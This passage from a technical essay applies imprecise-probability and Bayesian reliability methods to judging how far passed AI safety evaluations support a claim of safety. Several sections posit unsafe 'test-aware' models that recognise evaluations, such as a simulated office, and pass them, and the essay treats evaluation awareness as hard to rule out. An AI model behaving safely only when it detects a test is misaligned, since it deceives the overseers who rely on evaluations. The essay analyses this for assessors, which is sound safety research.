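If the condition fails, the verdict depends on whether the mixtures belong in the credal set. Isaac Levi thought they did. According to the *Historical appendix* to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on imprecise probabilities, he used sets of probabilities to represent conflict. He argued that someone torn between two probability functions should suspend judgement, which means not ruling out any potential resolution of the conflict. In his view, every weighted average of the two functions is a potential resolution.

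This argument is plausible if we consider only the prior for S. It would be odd for assessors to be undecided between 0.9 and 0.1 but exclude 0.5. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Levi never clearly explained why linear averages, and only those, should count as resolutions. He cited theorems by Blackwell and Girshick and by Harsanyi to support averaging conflicting values, but his argument for averaging beliefs is less clear.

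Another argument for convexity applies to a person who prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every prior in her set. Cozman notes that adding all the mixtures of those priors doesn't change her preferences between any two options, because a mixture's expected value is an average of the members' expected values. The convex set is the largest one that fits her preferences, so it commits her to the least. Cozman also reads Levi as implying that one may add the mixtures whenever necessary, since they don't change the upper and lower limits of any expected value.

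Mixing does not affect some claims about a pass. If every member gives S a probability above 0.9 after the pass, so does every mixture, because a mixture's new probability is an average of the members' new probabilities. Mixing also leaves the lower and upper probabilities unchanged. With or without mixtures, the two experts' lower probability rises from 0.1 to 0.105 and their upper probability from 0.9 to 0.918, so the pass confirms S under Elkin's previsions-based definition. Mixing can affect superconfirmation, however, because superconfirmation depends on the covariance, which contains the product P(S)P(E), and the product of two averages is generally not the average of the products.

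### The case against convexity

Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, object that convex sets cannot represent some natural kinds of knowledge. Suppose we know a factory has biased a die in one of two ways: either a one has probability 3/12 and a two has 1/12, or the reverse. Every other face has probability 1/6. A convex set that contains both distributions must also contain their equal mixture, which gives all six faces probability 1/6, although we know the die is not fair. Elkin's example of an urn of 100 balls, which cannot be 25.5% red, supports a similar objection.

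Both examples are weaker than they look, because they concern possible objective chances, and a degree of belief need not equal any of those chances. Someone who thinks that 25 and 26 red balls are equally likely should have a credence of 0.255 in drawing red. Someone who has no idea which way the die is biased can reasonably assign probability 1/6 to rolling a one on the next throw. Kyburg and Pittarelli accept that any number between the two extremes gives reasonable odds for a single bet, but point out that only odds at one of the extremes would break even over a long series of bets.

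They also describe a bettor whose odds are coherent but who should expect to lose in the long run. She knows that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5 and that the tosses are independent. For a pair of tosses, she posts odds based on the equal mixture of 0.1 and 0.5, which gives two heads a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails 0.17. An opponent sells her a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and buys one from her for $25.50 that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. Both prices are fair by her odds. But if the chance of heads is p, the opponent's expected profit is

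$$-250p^2+150p-12.5$$

The opponent's expected profit is zero if p is 0.1 or 0.5 and positive for every p in between, reaching $10 if p is 0.3. The opponent can therefore expect to profit without knowing the coin's bias.

The example shows that keeping the mixture's odds is a mistake when the chance might lie anywhere in the range. It doesn't show that she should have treated the tosses as independent in her own beliefs. Someone unsure of a coin's bias learns about the second toss from the first, even if the tosses are independent given the bias. The long-run loss also depends on her keeping her odds fixed, but she would revise them as results came in.

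They also object that convexity makes people needlessly indecisive. Levi's rule for choice, E-admissibility, counts an option as acceptable if it has the highest expected value under at least one member of the set. Adding mixtures can therefore make an option acceptable even if it is best under none of the original members. For example, suppose a full release is worth 10 if the model is safe and −10 if it is not, a limited release is worth 6 or −3, and withholding the model is worth 0. Full release is best if the probability of S is 0.9, withholding is best at 0.1, and limited release is best at 0.5. A convex set therefore permits all three options, while the set with only two members permits only full release and withholding. This example seems to favour Levi, since a limited release is a natural compromise between assessors who disagree this much. It also shows that mixtures can affect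 choices among three or more options, even though they don't affect preferences between two.

Jeffrey's point about independence is harder to answer. In Elkin's example, two weather forecasters disagree about both a biased coin and tomorrow's weather. The first gives heads a probability of 0.2 and rain 0.4, while the second gives heads 0.8 and rain 0.6. Both are sure that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. But if we average their probabilities, heads and rain together get 0.28 instead of the 0.25 that independence requires, so learning that the coin landed heads raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.56. In effect, a good guess about the coin counts as evidence of skill at forecasting rain. A convex set that contains both forecasters' probabilities has to include this average, even if everyone rejects the connection.

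Defenders of convex sets can define irrelevance for the set as a whole. Cozman's *Irrelevance and Independence Relations in Quasi-Bayesian Networks* (2013) defines one variable as irrelevant to another if learning its value leaves the set of probabilities for the other unchanged, even if the two are dependent under some members of the set. In Jeffrey's example, the convex set gives S every probability from 1/3 to 2/3 both before and after a pass, so the pass is irrelevant in this sense. But because of belief inertia, a pass can be irrelevant in this sense even when it superconfirms S, so the definition is a poor substitute for superirrelevance in judging evaluations.

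Assessors can also compromise without using linear mixtures. In Jeffrey's example, they could add a member to the set that gives S and E a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent. This meets the most persuasive part of Levi's argument, that the middle value for S should not be excluded, and keeps the judgement that the pass is irrelevant. A linear mixture belongs in the set if assessors think that one expert may be right about both the model and the test and the other wrong about both, but convexity should not be a general requirement.

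### Panels that average their experts

Panels often average their experts' probabilities, and the order in which they do it affects the result. Suppose the panel that consists of Experts 1 and 2 gives them equal weight:

| Procedure | P(S) before a pass | P(S) after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probability functions, then update | 0.5 | 0.391 |
| Let each expert update, then average | 0.5 | 0.512 |
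| Average the priors and the two pass rates separately, then update | 0.5 | 0.527 |

The first procedure is correct by Bayes's theorem if the weights are the panel's probabilities that each expert is right. The pass then supports Expert 2, who predicted it more confidently. If the weights only give each expert an equal say, the panel has no reason to change them after one result, and the second procedure makes more sense. That procedure always preserves a unanimous verdict, because the average rises if every expert's probability rises.

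The third procedure treats the safety of the model and the accuracy of the test as separate questions. With fixed weights, it also preserves unanimity, because if each expert's pass rate is higher for safe models than for unsafe ones, the average pass rate is too. It suits a panel that sees no connection between its experts' skill at judging models and at judging tests. But if an expert has a low prior for S because she has seen many unsafe models pass similar tests, her prior and her pass rates depend on the same experience, and averaging them separately discards that connection.

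Elkin argues that when all members of a group agree that one proposition is irrelevant to another, the group's opinion should also treat it as irrelevant. Kyburg and Pittarelli make an exception when the independence in the experts' probabilities is only a numerical accident. That exception is unlikely to apply when a panel knows that no model could fail a test, because the independence is then unlikely to be accidental. A panel that averaged its experts' probability functions might still treat passing such a test as evidence if the experts had given different probabilities to a pass, either by mistake or before learning how the test worked.

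A panel should also ask its experts for more than their probabilities of safety. Kyburg and Pittarelli imagine a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. The professors give New Jersey probabilities of 0.85 and 0.9, so he might weight them equally. But their full answers show that the second professor is certain Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Similarly, a panel that collects only priors for S cannot tell whether one expert expects half of all safe models to fail the test.

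If each expert states a prior and pass rates for safe and unsafe models before the test, the panel can check whether the lowest rate for safe models exceeds the highest for unsafe ones. For Experts 1 and 2, those rates are 0.50 and 0.90, so the check fails, and the panel should report their verdicts separately and investigate why they disagree about the test. Averaging their probability functions would also make later passes harder to interpret, because two evaluations may not be independent under the average even if both experts consider them independent given whether the model is safe.

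## Several passed evaluations that are not independent

A developer who reports several passed evaluations will want each pass to count as further evidence of safety. How much a second pass adds depends on how likely safe models and unsafe models each are to pass the second test once they have passed the first.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

Two evaluations are independent given the hypothesis if their results are independent among safe models and also among unsafe ones. If E₁ and E₂ are the two passes, this means

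$$P(E_1\wedge E_2\mid S)=P(E_1\mid S)\,P(E_2\mid S)$$

$$P(E_1\wedge E_2\mid \neg S)=P(E_1\mid \neg S)\,P(E_2\mid \neg S)$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the likelihood ratio for both passes, which is the product of the two separate ratios. In the running example, the ratio for two passes is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, which raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.862.

Whether or not the evaluations are independent, the second pass multiplies the odds of S by

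$$\frac{P(E_2\mid S\wedge E_1)}{P(E_2\mid \neg S\wedge E_1)}$$

This ratio compares how often safe and unsafe models that passed the first evaluation also pass the second. When the evaluations are not independent given the hypothesis, it equals the second evaluation's own likelihood ratio only if passing the first happens to change both pass rates by the same factor.

Evaluations that meet the condition can still have correlated results overall. In the running example, with a prior of 0.5, a first pass raises the probability of a second from 0.665 to 0.787, because a model that has passed once is more likely to be safe. Finding that models that pass one test tend to pass another therefore does not by itself show that the tests overlap.

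### Repeated tests and repeated templates

Suppose evaluators run a set of prompts twice on a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and grade both runs in the same way. If the model passes the first run, it is certain to pass the second whether or not it is safe, so the second pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is superirrelevant to S once the first result is known. An assessor who treated the passes as independent and multiplied their ratios would raise her probability of S from 0.5 to 0.862 instead of 0.714, and ten passes would raise it to about 0.9999.

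Overlap is harder to see when the prompts differ. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 prompts, but its designers wrote 50 templates and made 20 versions of each by changing names and amounts. An unsafe model has a 1% chance of failing on each template, and if it fails on one version it fails on all of them. It then passes the whole evaluation with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605. If the 1,000 prompts were independent, like the coding assistant's tests, it would pass with probability of about 0.00004. If safe models always pass, the likelihood ratio is 1.65 instead of about 23,000, and a pass raises a prior of 0.5 only to 0.623.

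Most real evaluations probably lie between these extremes. If each template has a 50% chance that its versions all succeed or fail together, and its versions are otherwise independent, the unsafe model passes with probability 0.0064. This is about the same as its chance of passing 500 independent prompts. Evaluators can estimate the overlap by checking whether earlier models that failed on one version of a template usually failed on the others.

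### Passes that together count against safety

Dependence can also make two passes together evidence against safety, even when each pass alone is evidence for it. Suppose two evaluations use the same simulated office. Safe models pass each with probability 0.90, and their failures are accidental and independent. Of the unsafe models, 85% recognise the office and pass both evaluations, and the other 15% fail both.

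| Result | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | P(S) afterwards, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on one evaluation | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.514 |
| Pass on both | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.488 |

If all members share these likelihoods and have non-dogmatic priors, each pass on its own superconfirms S, but both passes together superdisconfirm it. One pass and one failure would prove that the model is safe, because no unsafe model in the example gets a mixed result.

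Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption, but a mixture of unsafe models has a similar effect. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, explain that two results can be independent given a system's exact failure rate but dependent given only that the rate is above one in 1,000. "Unsafe" is a similarly broad hypothesis. In the earlier example, careless models pass an evaluation with probability 0.30 and test-aware models with probability 0.99. Suppose test-aware models account for a fifth of the probability assigned to "unsafe", and that evaluations are independent for each kind of model. The results are still dependent across all unsafe models, because each pass makes it more likely that an unsafe model is test-aware.

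| Passes in a row | Ratio if multiplied | Correct ratio | P(S) afterwards, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 0.684 |
| 2 | 4.70 | 3.37 | 0.771 |
| 4 | 22 | 4.10 | 0.804 |
| 10 | 2,300 | 3.31 | 0.768 |
| 40 | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 0.96 | 0.490 |

After the fourth pass, each additional pass lowers the probability that the model is safe, because by then almost all the remaining unsafe models are test-aware, and these fail less often than safe models do. After forty passes in a row, the assessor is slightly less confident that the model is safe than she was before any tests.

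Assessors can work out the worst case without knowing how the evaluations depend on each other. If safe models pass two evaluations with probabilities a₁ and a₂, they pass both with probability at least a₁ + a₂ − 1. Unsafe models pass both with probability at most the smaller of their two pass rates. In the running example these limits are 0.90 and 0.38, so two passes have a likelihood ratio of at least 2.37 and superconfirm S whatever the dependence. In the simulated office the limits are 0.80 and 0.85, which don't determine whether two passes superconfirm S. Each evaluation with a 5% accidental failure rate lowers the first limit by 0.05. With the rates of the running example, superconfirmation is therefore guaranteed for up to twelve evaluations, but not for thirteen. If safe models never fail, passes cannot jointly count against safety, however dependent they are.

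### Independence in a credal set

For a single probability function, two results are independent if the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. Except where a result has probability zero, this is equivalent to saying that learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. For a credal set the two ideas come apart, and Cozman reviews about a dozen notions of independence. The following are the most relevant to evaluations:

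- Two results are stochastically independent under every member if each member gives their conjunction the product of their probabilities. Cozman calls this strict independence.
- One result is epistemically irrelevant to another if learning it leaves the lower and upper probabilities of the other unchanged. If each is irrelevant to the other, they are epistemically independent.
- Two results are strongly independent if the credal set consists of members under which they are stochastically independent, together with all the mixtures of those members.

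Superconfirmation compares each member's probability for S before and after the evidence. An assessor who wants to multiply likelihood ratios therefore needs the results to be stochastically independent under every member, both given S and given "not safe". Strong independence is not enough, because it adds mixtures under which the results can be dependent, as in Jeffrey's example.

Epistemic irrelevance is weaker still. Suppose assessors believe that an unsafe model passes each of two evaluations with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and that learning the result of one does not change the bounds for the other. Cozman, following Walley, describes the largest credal set with these bounds. One distribution in this set assigns a probability of 2/9 to two passes, 2/9 to each of the two mixed results, and 1/3 to two failures. Under this distribution, the probability of passing the second evaluation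 is 4/9 before any results, 1/2 after a pass on the first, and 2/5 after a failure. The results are dependent, but all three probabilities are within the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, so the lower and upper probabilities do not change.

An assessor who looked only at the bounds on the probability of two passes would miss the dependence. In this example, those bounds are 0.16 and 0.25, the same as under stochastic independence. But the probability of exactly one pass ranges from 0.444 to 0.545, whereas under stochastic independence it would range only from 0.48 to 0.50.

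Epistemic irrelevance can hold in one direction only, so a developer who has shown that evaluation A is irrelevant to evaluation B has not shown that B is irrelevant to A. Suppose an unsafe model passes A with probability exactly 0.5. Its probability of passing B is between 0.4 and 0.8 whether it passed or failed A, but the exact value may differ between the two cases. Learning the result of A leaves the bounds for B unchanged. Learning that the model passed B, however, widens the probability that it passes A from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3.

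Even if two results are stochastically independent under every member of the set, one can still be informative about the other for the set as a whole. Cozman reports an extreme case from de Campos and Moral, which we can restate with two experts. One is certain that the model will pass both evaluations, and the other is certain that it will fail both. For each expert the results are trivially independent, because the expert is already certain of both. But the first result proves one expert wrong, which leaves only the other's prediction for the second result.

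Judgements of independence can greatly narrow the bounds. In an example with five yes-or-no variables, Cozman calculates that the probability of one variable given another is between 0.386 and 0.446 if the extreme members of the set respect the stated independences. Without any judgements of irrelevance, the same figures allow every value from 0 to 1. Assessors who assume independence without evidence may therefore get most of their precision from that assumption.

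### Long runs of correlated tests

Software engineers have studied how a small doubt about independence affects a long record of successful tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which failures can come in clusters. A system fails on any given test with probability x, and a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is

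$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, and the probability is 1 − x for any number of tests. For an unsafe AI model that fails 1% of the time, the formula gives these probabilities of passing 1,000 tests:

| Probability that a failure follows a failure | Probability of 1,000 passes |
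|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent tests) | 0.00004 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.99 |

Salako and Zhao then consider assessors who mostly believe that the tests are independent but give a 5% probability to positive correlation and another 5% to negative correlation. The aim is to show that a system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, a target set for part of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, which calculates the lowest probability of meeting the target under any prior that fits the assessors' stated beliefs. At first this probability is close to the one calculated by assuming independence. As tests without failure accumulate, it rises more slowly, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. It eventually falls if the assessors give positive correlation any probability above zero. Their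 doubt about negative correlation has no visible effect.

The reason is the same as for the forty passes. A good system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only about a 0.00005 chance of passing a million independent tests. A system that just misses the target passes them all with probability 0.9999 if the tests are perfectly correlated. A long enough record of passes therefore favours the explanation that the tests are correlated and the system misses the target. Salako and Zhao suggest that this could happen because the tests are too easy, or because a faulty oracle (the procedure that decides whether each output is correct) misses the failures.

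The fall to zero depends on the assumption that the system is not perfect. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2023) also consider a system that might have no faults. Confidence then never falls as passes accumulate, but it has a ceiling. Their formula gives a ceiling of about 93.3% for assessors who are 70% sure that the system is fault-free and give positive correlation a probability of 5%. Salako and Zhao think a fault-free system is possible for simple protection software but not for self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning. The same reasoning rules it out for general-purpose AI models.

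Small doubts about independence can matter a lot in this worst-case analysis. In one example that rules out a perfect system, a system passes 100,000 tests. If assessors are certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the system's failure rate is at most 0.000047. If they assign a 0.35% probability to positive correlation between the tests, they can be 99% confident only that the rate is at most 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

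A few failures can help, because when a system fails some tests and passes others, the results cannot be perfectly correlated. Confidence can then approach certainty as further passes accumulate, but this takes much more testing and doesn't work for assessors who started with too strong a belief in correlation. For AI evaluations, an easier way to get some of this benefit is to show that the test can catch a failure, for instance by giving the grader transcripts in which a model has misbehaved.

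### Safety arguments with two legs

A developer can add a different kind of evidence instead of extending one test. Barrett and colleagues found that a chain of seven claims needed very high confidence in each, and suggested that several diverse arguments for the same claim might ease the problem. Engineers call such a combination a multi-legged argument. The idea comes from safety systems with two different components, either of which can prevent an accident. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, ask whether diverse arguments can increase confidence in a claim, as diverse components have made such systems more reliable.

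Littlewood and Wright examine a two-legged argument that a system's failure rate is at most one in 1,000. "Doubt" is the probability that this claim is false. One leg is based on testing, and the other on a formal check that the software matches its specification. The testing leg fails if the oracle, which judges whether test results are correct, is faulty. The formal leg fails if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes a check against a wrong specification.

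In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and both together leave 0.045. The second leg helps, but multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give only 0.014. The link between the hidden faults can matter more than the probability of either. In another calculation, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The remaining doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is certain to be right whenever the specification is wrong, but 0.098, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is certain to be faulty in those cases.

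Littlewood and Wright also found an example in which passing a second evaluation lowers confidence. The prior probability of the claim is 0.8001. Successful testing alone raises it to 0.999627, and a successful check alone raises it to 0.9659, but both together raise it only to 0.9671. The system was very unlikely to pass a check against a correct specification, so the pass makes it more likely that the specification is wrong. Faults in the specification and the test oracle tend to occur together, so the pass also makes a faulty oracle more likely. The probability that both are faulty rises from 0.04% after the tests alone to 3.7% after the check as well.

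They concede that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, including the near-certainty at the start that the specification is correct. They also searched for the opposite case, in which successful testing lowers confidence after a successful check, and found none. The example is best read as a warning against assuming that two supportive results must be better than one. The more ordinary example, in which the second leg helps but much less than it would if the legs were independent, is probably a better guide to AI safety cases.

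### Does varied evidence confirm more strongly?

Philosophers have a similar debate about the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of one kind. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann challenged it in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), using models of possibly unreliable instruments.

A simplified version of their argument applies to graders. A reliable grader passes safe models and fails unsafe ones. An unreliable one ignores the model's behaviour and passes it at random with probability g each time. Let r be the probability that a grader is reliable. Two passes then have these likelihood ratios:

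$$\text{same grader: } 1+\frac{r}{(1-r)g^2}\qquad\qquad \text{separate graders: } \left(1+\frac{r}{(1-r)g}\right)^2$$

If r and g are both 0.1, the ratio is 12.1 when both passes come from one grader and 4.5 when they come from two. The less varied evidence is stronger because an unreliable grader would rarely pass a model twice by chance, so two passes from the same grader suggest that it is reliable. One pass from each of two graders is weaker evidence that either is reliable.

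The result depends on how unreliable graders behave. François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources may have a lasting bias instead of answering at random. If an unreliable grader either passes everything or fails everything, a second pass from it adds nothing, and separate graders are always better. He also found that the thesis needs qualifying when sources are only partly independent.

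Claveau's assumption seems closer to how AI evaluations typically fail, since a grader that overlooks a type of misbehaviour will probably overlook it again. Even when errors are random, one grader is better only if r/(1 − r) + 2g is below 1, which is impossible if an unreliable grader passes at least half of all models. Variety in safety evaluations is therefore usually worthwhile if it removes a fault the tests would otherwise share.

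### Evidence that two evaluations are distinct

Different names or different teams are weak evidence that two evaluations are independent. Littlewood and Wright say that safety arguments whose legs differ only in who did the work have some protection against identical human mistakes. But they also report that studies of software systems with diverse components have found independence extremely hard to achieve.

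The most direct evidence of whether two evaluations are independent would come from running both on models known to be unsafe. Suppose evaluators have 100 such models and 38 pass each test. If the tests are independent given "not safe", about 14 models should pass both. If 35 do, the second test catches only 3 of the 38 unsafe models that the first misses. If safe models pass each test 95% of the time, independently, two passes have a likelihood ratio of 6.25 in favor of "safe" when 14 unsafe models pass both, but only 2.6 when 35 do. Evaluators would also need results from running both tests on safe models. And they would have to argue that their unsafe examples, which they may have deliberately trained to misbehave, resemble the unsafe models they are worried about.

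Where such records don't exist, assessors can look for causes that would make an unsafe model pass both tests:

- **Data.** Evaluators should check whether the tests share templates or source material, and whether the developer trained the model on either. A newly written set of tasks that nobody used in training would be better evidence than a second public benchmark.
- **Graders.** If both tests use the same grader and it has a 5% chance of missing the relevant misbehaviour altogether, no number of passes can have a likelihood ratio above 20. With two graders whose faults are independent, the limit for the pair is 400. People can mark a sample of transcripts again to see whether the graders miss the same things.
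- **Scaffolds.** A scaffold is the software that runs the model and gives it tools. If it blocks the dangerous action in both tests, both passes are uninformative. Evaluators can check this by confirming that the action is possible and by repeating some tasks in a different scaffold.
- **Evaluation awareness.** A model that recognises tests can pass evaluations that share no data, grader or scaffold. Evaluators would need evidence that at least one of the tests is hard to distinguish from real use, or that recognising it does not change the model's behaviour.

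Evaluation awareness is the hardest of these to rule out, because it depends on the model as well as on the tests. If a model recognises two evaluations as tests, passing both may provide little more evidence of safety than passing one, even if the evaluations have nothing else in common.

Removing one shared cause justifies only a partial increase in the joint likelihood ratio. Assessors who cannot estimate the remaining dependence can include probability distributions with different degrees of dependence in their credal set and calculate the joint ratio under each. The smallest joint ratio, rather than the product of the separate ratios, is the one to use when calculating how much the passes raise the lowest probability of safety.

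## How far passed tests raise the lowest probability of safety

Assessors can calculate that smallest ratio exactly for one simple kind of evaluation. Suppose a model completes n independent tasks without a severe unauthorised action. The tasks are representative of deployment, so the model's underlying rate of such actions is the same in the test as in use. As before, S is the hypothesis that this rate is at most b. A clean record superconfirms S for any set of non-dogmatic priors. How far it raises the lowest probability of S depends on the assessors' priors for the rate.

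### A clean record always supports a low rate

A model with rate x completes n tasks cleanly with probability $(1-x)^n$, which falls as x rises. A safe model has a rate of at most b, so it passes with probability at least $(1-b)^n$. An unsafe model passes with a lower probability than that. Each member's pass rate for safe models is an average over rates up to b, and its pass rate for unsafe models is an average over rates above b. So under every member

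$$P(E\mid S)\;\ge\;(1-b)^n\;>\;P(E\mid \neg S)$$

By the sign formula, the pass raises the probability of S under every member with a non-dogmatic prior, whatever the prior's shape and even after only one clean task. Members can have different likelihoods because they weight the possible rates differently, but no member gives an unsafe model a higher chance of passing than a safe one. Averaging the members can't reverse this result, since every member's pass rate for safe models exceeds every member's pass rate for unsafe ones.

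The same argument applies to an evaluation that tolerates a few failures, as long as the assessors learn only that the model passed. It fails if they learn the exact number of failures. One failure in 1,000 tasks is most probable at a rate of 0.001, so it is evidence against both much lower and much higher rates. If b is 0.001, this result raises the probability of S from 0.5 to 0.999 for a member that splits its probability equally between rates of 0.001 and 0.01, but lowers it from 0.5 to 0.035 for a member that splits its probability equally between 0.00001 and 0.002.

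### When the lowest probability does not move

Suppose the assessors agree only that S has a prior probability of c. Their credal set then contains every prior that gives S that probability. One such prior assigns probability c to a rate of exactly b and the rest to a slightly higher rate. Models with these two rates pass almost equally often, so the test barely distinguishes them. With c = 0.7, b = 0.001 and a higher rate of 0.00101, a clean record of 3,000 tasks raises the probability of S only to 0.706.

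Other members of the set put the second rate closer to b, so their probabilities rise less. The lowest probability of S therefore stays at c, however large n is. This is belief inertia again, although every member gives S the same moderate prior.

Few people would hold such a prior, since it assumes that the model either just meets the limit or just misses it. But the assessors have said nothing that excludes it. They have to say more about the rate to get a better result.

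### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors can, for example, state their confidence in a stronger claim than the one they need. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes this reasoning in the licensing of Sizewell B. Experts could not agree that the main software protection system met its target of one failure in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough. Some of those involved seem to have argued that, because they were reasonably confident the system met the original target, they could safely treat the weaker claim as true.

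Bishop and colleagues formalized this argument with an early version of conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method that Salako and Zhao later used for correlated tests. An expert states one belief, such as 99% confidence that a system fails on at most 0.0005 of demands, and the method finds the highest probability of failure on the next demand that fits this belief. Before testing, that maximum is 0.0105, because the worst prior puts the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. After 50 demands without failure, it falls to 0.000573. With more such demands it approaches 0.0005 but never goes below it, because the expert has not said how probable any lower rate is.

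Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the probability that a self-driving car's failure rate is below a required bound, which corresponds to the probability of S. Suppose the assessors give probability c to a rate of at most e, where e is smaller than b. The worst prior puts c at e itself, because models at that rate pass less often than any with a lower rate. It puts nothing between e and b, since that would count towards S. The remaining 1 − c goes just above b, where unsafe models pass most often. The lowest probability of S after n clean tasks is therefore

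$$\underline{P}(S\mid E)=\frac{c(1-e)^n}{c(1-e)^n+(1-c)(1-b)^n}$$

If c = 0.7, e = 0.0001, b = 0.001 and n = 3,000, a model with failure rate e passes all 3,000 tests with probability 0.741, and one with a rate just above b does so with probability 0.050. The likelihood ratio is therefore 14.9, and passing every test raises the lowest probability of S from 0.7 to 0.972.

The table keeps c at 0.7 and b at 0.001, and shows how the result depends on e.

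| Clean tasks | e = 0.0001 | e = 0.0005 | e = 0.0009 | e = b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.794 | 0.721 | 0.700 |
| 3,000 | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.759 | 0.700 |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | 0.966 | 0.794 | 0.700 |

The lowest likelihood ratio is roughly the exponential of n(b − e), so the gap between the two rates matters as much as the number of tests. Raising the lowest probability to 0.95 takes 2,329 clean tasks if e is 0.0001 and about 21,000 if e is 0.0009. If b is below e, the lowest probability is 0 after any number of tests, because some members put no probability on rates as low as b. Zhao and colleagues consider this a strength of the method, since the assessors have given no reason to trust a claim that the rate is that low.

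The method can require less or more testing than the usual statistics, depending on how confident the assessors are at the start. In 2013 human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A RAND Corporation study calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues' method requires only 69 million if the assessors start out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but 476 million if they start out 10% confident of that.

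If the failure rate has no lower limit, a single failure reduces the lowest probability of S to 0, because some prior in the set puts all of c on a perfect model, which can't fail. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming a minimum rate, since tyres and engines sometimes fail whatever the software does. Suppose the assessors in the example rule out any rate below 0.00001. One failure in 3,000 tasks then lowers the lowest probability of S from 0.7 to 0.31, and the model would have to complete about 7,400 tasks with no second failure to raise it to 0.972.

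### The rule of three

The rule of three is a simpler way to report a clean record, and it uses no prior. After n clean tests, statisticians give 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a model with that rate has about a 0.05 probability of completing all n tasks cleanly. The 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. For 3,000 tasks the bound is 0.001.

The rule is also useful for planning. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures in use by multiplying the probability of failure per query by the number of queries. By this formula, a model that takes severe unauthorised actions at a rate of 0.001 per task would take about 1,000 in a million tasks. Reducing that to one would require a rate of one in a million, and supporting that rate would require three million tests without a failure.

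The 95% in the rule means that if the failure rate were above 0.001, a clean record of 3,000 tasks would have a probability below 5%. It is not the probability that the model is safe. If the assessors who could say only that S had a prior of 0.7 have this record, their lowest probability for S is still 0.7.

Someone who treats the 95% as a probability of safety is in effect using a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues found that this prior and the RAND method require almost exactly the same number of miles. A uniform prior gives S a probability of only 0.001 before the test and 0.95 after 3,000 clean tasks, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 19,000. The ratio is so large because the prior puts nearly all of its probability for "unsafe" on rates like 0.1 or 0.5, which a long clean record rules out. An assessor who fears that the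 model's rate is only slightly above b cannot justify using that ratio.

### Walley's imprecise beta model

Peter Walley's imprecise beta model is a compromise between a single prior and the set of all priors. It uses beta distributions, a standard form of prior for an unknown rate. Each has an expected rate t and a prior strength s, which works like a count of imaginary earlier tests. With s = 2 and t = 0.5, for example, the assessor reasons as if she had already seen one failure and one clean task. Walley keeps s fixed and lets t take every value strictly between 0 and 1. The general version, for more than two outcomes, is the imprecise Dirichlet model. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) reports his advice to choose s between 1 and 2.

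Before any tests, the probability of S ranges from 0 to 1. The set can still learn, because s is fixed. The similar family of priors that Bradley described suffered from inertia because its strength had no upper limit. After n clean tasks, the lowest probability of S comes from members with t close to 1, for which nearly all the imaginary tests were failures. With s = 2 it is

$$\underline{P}(S\mid E)=1-(1-b)^{n+1}-(n+1)\,b\,(1-b)^n$$

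With s = 1, the lowest probability is $1-(1-b)^n$, the confidence level behind the rule of three. An assessor who adopts this set with s = 1 can therefore read the rule's 95% as a lower probability of safety. The next table compares the lowest probability that the rate is at most 0.001 under these two sets and under conservative Bayesian inference with c = 0.7 and e = 0.0001.

| Clean tasks | Conservative inference | Beta model, s = 2 | Beta model, s = 1 |
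|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

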